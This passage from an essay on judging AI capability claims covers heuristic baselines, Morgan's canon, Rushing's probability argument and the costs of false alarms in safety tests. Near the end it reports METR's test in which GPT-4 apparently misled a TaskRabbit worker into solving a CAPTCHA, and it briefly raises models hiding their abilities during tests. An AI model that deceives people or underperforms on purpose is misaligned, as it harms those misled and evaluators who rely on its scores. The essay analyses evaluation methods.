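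It is fair to require researchers to finalize a heuristic before scoring it on held-out items, so that the answers used to score it play no part in its design.

How large the heuristic may be, and how much it may train on, depends on the question. Researchers who want to know whether anything could pass a test without the ability can be generous, as Brown and colleagues were when they trained a blind model on the test itself. But a heuristic meant to explain how a particular system got its score shouldn't need more storage or examples than that system could have had. A solver that needs 100,000 labelled questions poorly explains the success of a model that was never given any like them. This limit is loose for large language models because they are huge and outsiders seldom know what they trained on.

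The heuristic also must not get help from something that has the ability being tested. Block imagines a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. He plays brilliantly, but only because the grandmasters supply his moves. An agent that copies a programmer's published fix does much the same thing.

Some artificial intelligence researchers would exclude Block's machine by adding a requirement to the definition of intelligence that a system must avoid an explosive search. Block replies that this concedes that inner processing matters. Researchers who limit their baselines can accept this, since they are usually asking how a system gets its answers.

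### Skills made of many heuristics

Block also suggested that a much smaller machine might do as well as most people by combining some stored conversations with a bag of tricks. Some real abilities of language models seem to work a little like this.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models answer problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced one component's activations at a time with those from another problem and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and later layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance, together with the other important components.

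Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single neuron has to produce the answer 158, because many neurons each contribute a little to it.

To check that the patterns mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of heuristic. Accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The remaining heuristics still favoured the right answer, which helps explain why accuracy didn't collapse. Removing neurons for several heuristics that applied to the same problem did much more damage than removing equally many neurons for heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close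 to zero.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Llama 3 8B's heuristics can't be a table with a separate neuron for each problem, because the researchers examined only 3,200 important neurons for addition and the study's range includes about 500,000 additions. In that range, both numbers and their sum are between 0 and 1,000.

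The finding applies to models from 2024 or earlier that answered without writing out any working. These models also read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, so they couldn't easily carry digits as a person would. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read each digit separately might work differently. The researchers also caution that they defined the heuristic types by looking for patterns people can recognise.

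If an ability can consist of thousands of heuristics, "it only uses heuristics" is a weak objection to a system. On the usual view, a skill differs from a shortcut in that it carries over to new conditions. Always answering "2" to questions about how many chairs are in a room is a shortcut by this standard. The arithmetic heuristics work on many problems, though not perfectly even within the range tested, and Nikankin and colleagues think no such heuristic is likely to work for all possible results.

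The new conditions are hard to choose because every method fails somewhere. A child who knows the times tables but not long multiplication can work out 7 × 8 but not 213 × 261. Whether she has the claimed skill depends on whether the claim covers only single digits or any two numbers. Researchers need to state the range of a claim before they test it. Otherwise a supporter can narrow the range after a failure, or a sceptic can widen it after a success.

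The baseline needs testing in the new conditions too. If a solver made of many heuristics keeps its score there, nobody can be sure that the solver lacks the ability, so beating it is no longer a sensible requirement.

### People also use cues

Some philosophers and psychologists think that sceptics hold machines to a standard that people wouldn't meet. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses his earlier term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability. Critics had complained that game-playing networks exploit the scoring rules instead of learning the game. Buckner points out that people do this too. In the video game Fallout 4, for example, some players build and dismantle copper statues for 12 hours to collect small rewards. Nobody concludes that these players have misunderstood the game, and the usual remedy is to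 change its rules.

He also describes unfair comparisons in animal psychology. Researchers have tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, then treated any difference in the results as a difference between the species.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, makes a related argument about failures. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that unsupported things fall, but have poor control of their hands.

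Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog, though people can't see them. When researchers made the classifiers view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them also made people see a dog in a brief glimpse.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Image classifiers confidently labelled some meaningless patterns as objects such as a crossword puzzle. People who also had to choose from a list of labels agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
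- **Adapt the task to each.** People's recognition of an object drops suddenly when a picture shows slightly too little of it, while classifiers at first seemed to decline gradually. Their accuracy dropped suddenly too when researchers chose the fragments to suit the classifiers.

Fairer tests don't always remove the difference. Researchers once taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, since he couldn't be expected to make the sounds of English. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar. Similarly, nine image networks could learn whether two shapes touched, but were at or near chance in judging whether they were the same. Firestone argues that none of his three adjustments would explain this away. (Those networks are far older than the leading models of 2026.)

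The objection is a good reason not to treat every failure as a missing ability, but it is a much weaker defense of a success that a baseline can match. If people could answer questions about X-rays without seeing the images, their scores wouldn't be evidence that they could read X-rays either. The fair response is to run the control on people as well. Doctors' scores may still deserve more trust, because there is usually other evidence of their ability, such as their training and work with patients.

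The distinction between competence and performance can also be used to excuse any failure, unless someone identifies the obstacle and shows that removing it helps. The help mustn't do the task for the system, as telling GPT-4 that a character had recognised what was in a transparent container did.

### Morgan's canon

Animal psychologists have argued about a stricter rule for more than a century. In 1894 Lloyd Morgan wrote that nobody should attribute an animal's action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. This rule, now called Morgan's canon, is the source of the maxim that Geirhos and colleagues adapted for machine learning. If a heuristic can explain a benchmark score, the canon seems to imply that the system has only the heuristic.

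Morgan himself wrote that an explanation needn't be simple to be true, and *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* says that the many people who read the canon as a rule in favour of simple explanations misrepresent it. It often isn't clear which explanation is simpler. Block's machine does nothing more sophisticated than search a list, but the list has more entries than the universe has particles. A general rule for holding a conversation might require a higher faculty but far less storage.

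Critics of the canon say that researchers should prefer the explanation with more evidence behind it. *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* lets researchers use simplicity to come up with hypotheses but not to choose between them. This smaller role suits baseline controls. A simple heuristic is a good place to start because it is easy to build and test. But it weakens a capability claim because it predicts the same score, and a complicated heuristic that did so would weaken the claim just as much.

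When a baseline heuristic matches a system's score, the match also doesn't justify the canon's conclusion that the heuristic explains the system's performance. The evidence leaves that question open.

### When success counts for nothing

An even stricter rule would ignore successful behaviour unless there was a theoretical reason to count it as evidence. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds this rule in the work of several critics of language models. They worry that people attribute minds too readily, and some say that good answers are no evidence of understanding unless a system has a feature such as *symbol grounding*, a connection between its words and the things they refer to. Rushing is concerned with safety tests, which use behaviour to look for abilities such as deception.

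He expresses the rule in probabilities. Let H be the hypothesis that the system has the ability, E the event that it passes the test, and A the presence of the theoretical feature. The rule has four parts:

1. P(H | E) = P(H)
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A)
3. P(H | not E, not A) < P(H | not A)
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E)

The first part is that passing is no evidence by itself. The second is that passing is evidence if the system has the feature, and the third is that failing counts against the ability if the system lacks the feature. The fourth is that the feature makes the ability more likely in a system that has passed.

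Rushing proves that together these imply P(A | not E) > P(A | E), so a system that fails is more likely to have the feature than one that passes. An example with invented numbers shows why:

| Result | Chance of the ability, feature present (%) | Chance of the ability, feature absent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 80 | 30 |
| Fail | 60 | 10 |

Passing raises the chance of having the ability by 20 points in both columns. For passing to make no difference overall, the systems that pass must have the feature less often than those that fail. If 40% of the systems that pass have the feature, their overall chance of having the ability is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. The systems that fail must then have the feature 80% of the time to reach the same overall chance, since 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

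Rushing calls this absurd. Under this rule, failing to answer questions would count as evidence that a rubbish bin has symbol grounding, and answering them would count as evidence that a student lacks it.

Allowing success to count as very weak evidence doesn't easily solve the problem. If passing raises the probability of the ability by only a tiny amount ε, then

P(H | E) − P(H | not E) = ε / P(not E)

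Rushing argues that if the right-hand side is still tiny, the same absurdity follows in most cases. If it isn't, failure must be very rare, so sophisticated behaviour must be common.

This is a strong argument against a blanket rule, but it doesn't apply to a baseline control. Someone who has built a heuristic that passes a particular test has a specific reason to think passing it is weak evidence. Passing would also be weak evidence about a system with symbol grounding, if that system could use the same heuristic. The absurdity arises only for someone who insists that symbol grounding makes the same result much more informative. Rushing himself recommends judging behaviour by the best available models of what could have caused it, and revising those models when behaviour is surprising. A tuned heuristic is one such model, and its score has been measured.

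### The costs of false alarms and missed abilities

Rushing's argument is about probability, not the consequences of mistakes, and he sets aside the possibility that a model might hide its abilities. But those consequences also affect how much proof to demand. A false positive credits a system with an ability it lacks, and a false negative misses one it has. Rushing notes that critics of safety tests worry about false positives, which could hold up useful tools or distract people from real harms. For a dangerous ability, a false negative may be much worse.

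Suppose that missing the ability would cost M, that an unnecessary precaution would cost F, and that the precaution would prevent the harm. If p is the probability that the system has the ability, the precaution is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If missing the ability would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. In the earlier example with a tuned heuristic, the probability that the system has the ability came out at 37%. That is far too low to justify announcing the ability, but more than high enough to justify the precaution.

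For a hospital choosing a model to read X-rays, relying on a model that can't read them could be the worse mistake. If it were 20 times as bad as rejecting one that can, the hospital should want a probability above 95% that the model can read them. The same 37% probability would then be a good reason not to use it. The baseline helps to estimate the probability in both cases, but it can't determine how high the probability needs to be.

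### When only the output matters

Sometimes nobody needs to know how a system produced its output. METR tested whether GPT-4 could get a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a CAPTCHA. According to Rushing, METR claimed that GPT-4 had deceived the worker autonomously. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that the model had needed a lot of prompting and guidance, and that it might not have the kind of beliefs that lying requires.

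The point about beliefs matters for the claim that GPT-4 can lie in the way a person does, because that claim is about the mechanism. But false statements can mislead a worker whether or not there is a belief behind them, and reading the message is enough to establish only whether the model produced a harmful one.

If a person had to steer GPT-4 through each step of a test, the result is weak evidence of what GPT-4 would do by itself. Evaluators could take the guidance away, or give the same guidance to a much weaker model. If the weaker model did equally well, the person was probably supplying most of the skill.

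Predictions about hacking need a control for the same reason. An agent that breaks into a system by following published instructions has still broken in, and it might do so again wherever those instructions work. But its success is poor evidence that it could break into a system whose weaknesses nobody has described. A test score can predict both kinds of attack only if evaluators separate the passes that relied on published solutions from the rest.

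A hospital can avoid some of this by testing a model on a random sample of its own recent cases. If future cases are similar and the model works under the same conditions, its accuracy on the sample directly estimates its accuracy in use, even if it relies on shortcuts. But the estimate may fail when the hospital buys a new scanner or another hospital adopts the model. The pneumonia detector that partly relied on identifying the hospital shows how this can happen.

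Low scores need checking too. A model may fail a test of a dangerous ability because it refused, misunderstood the answer format or lacked a tool that a criminal would give it. Evaluators should remove these obstacles and retest the model before they take the failure as a sign that it is safe.
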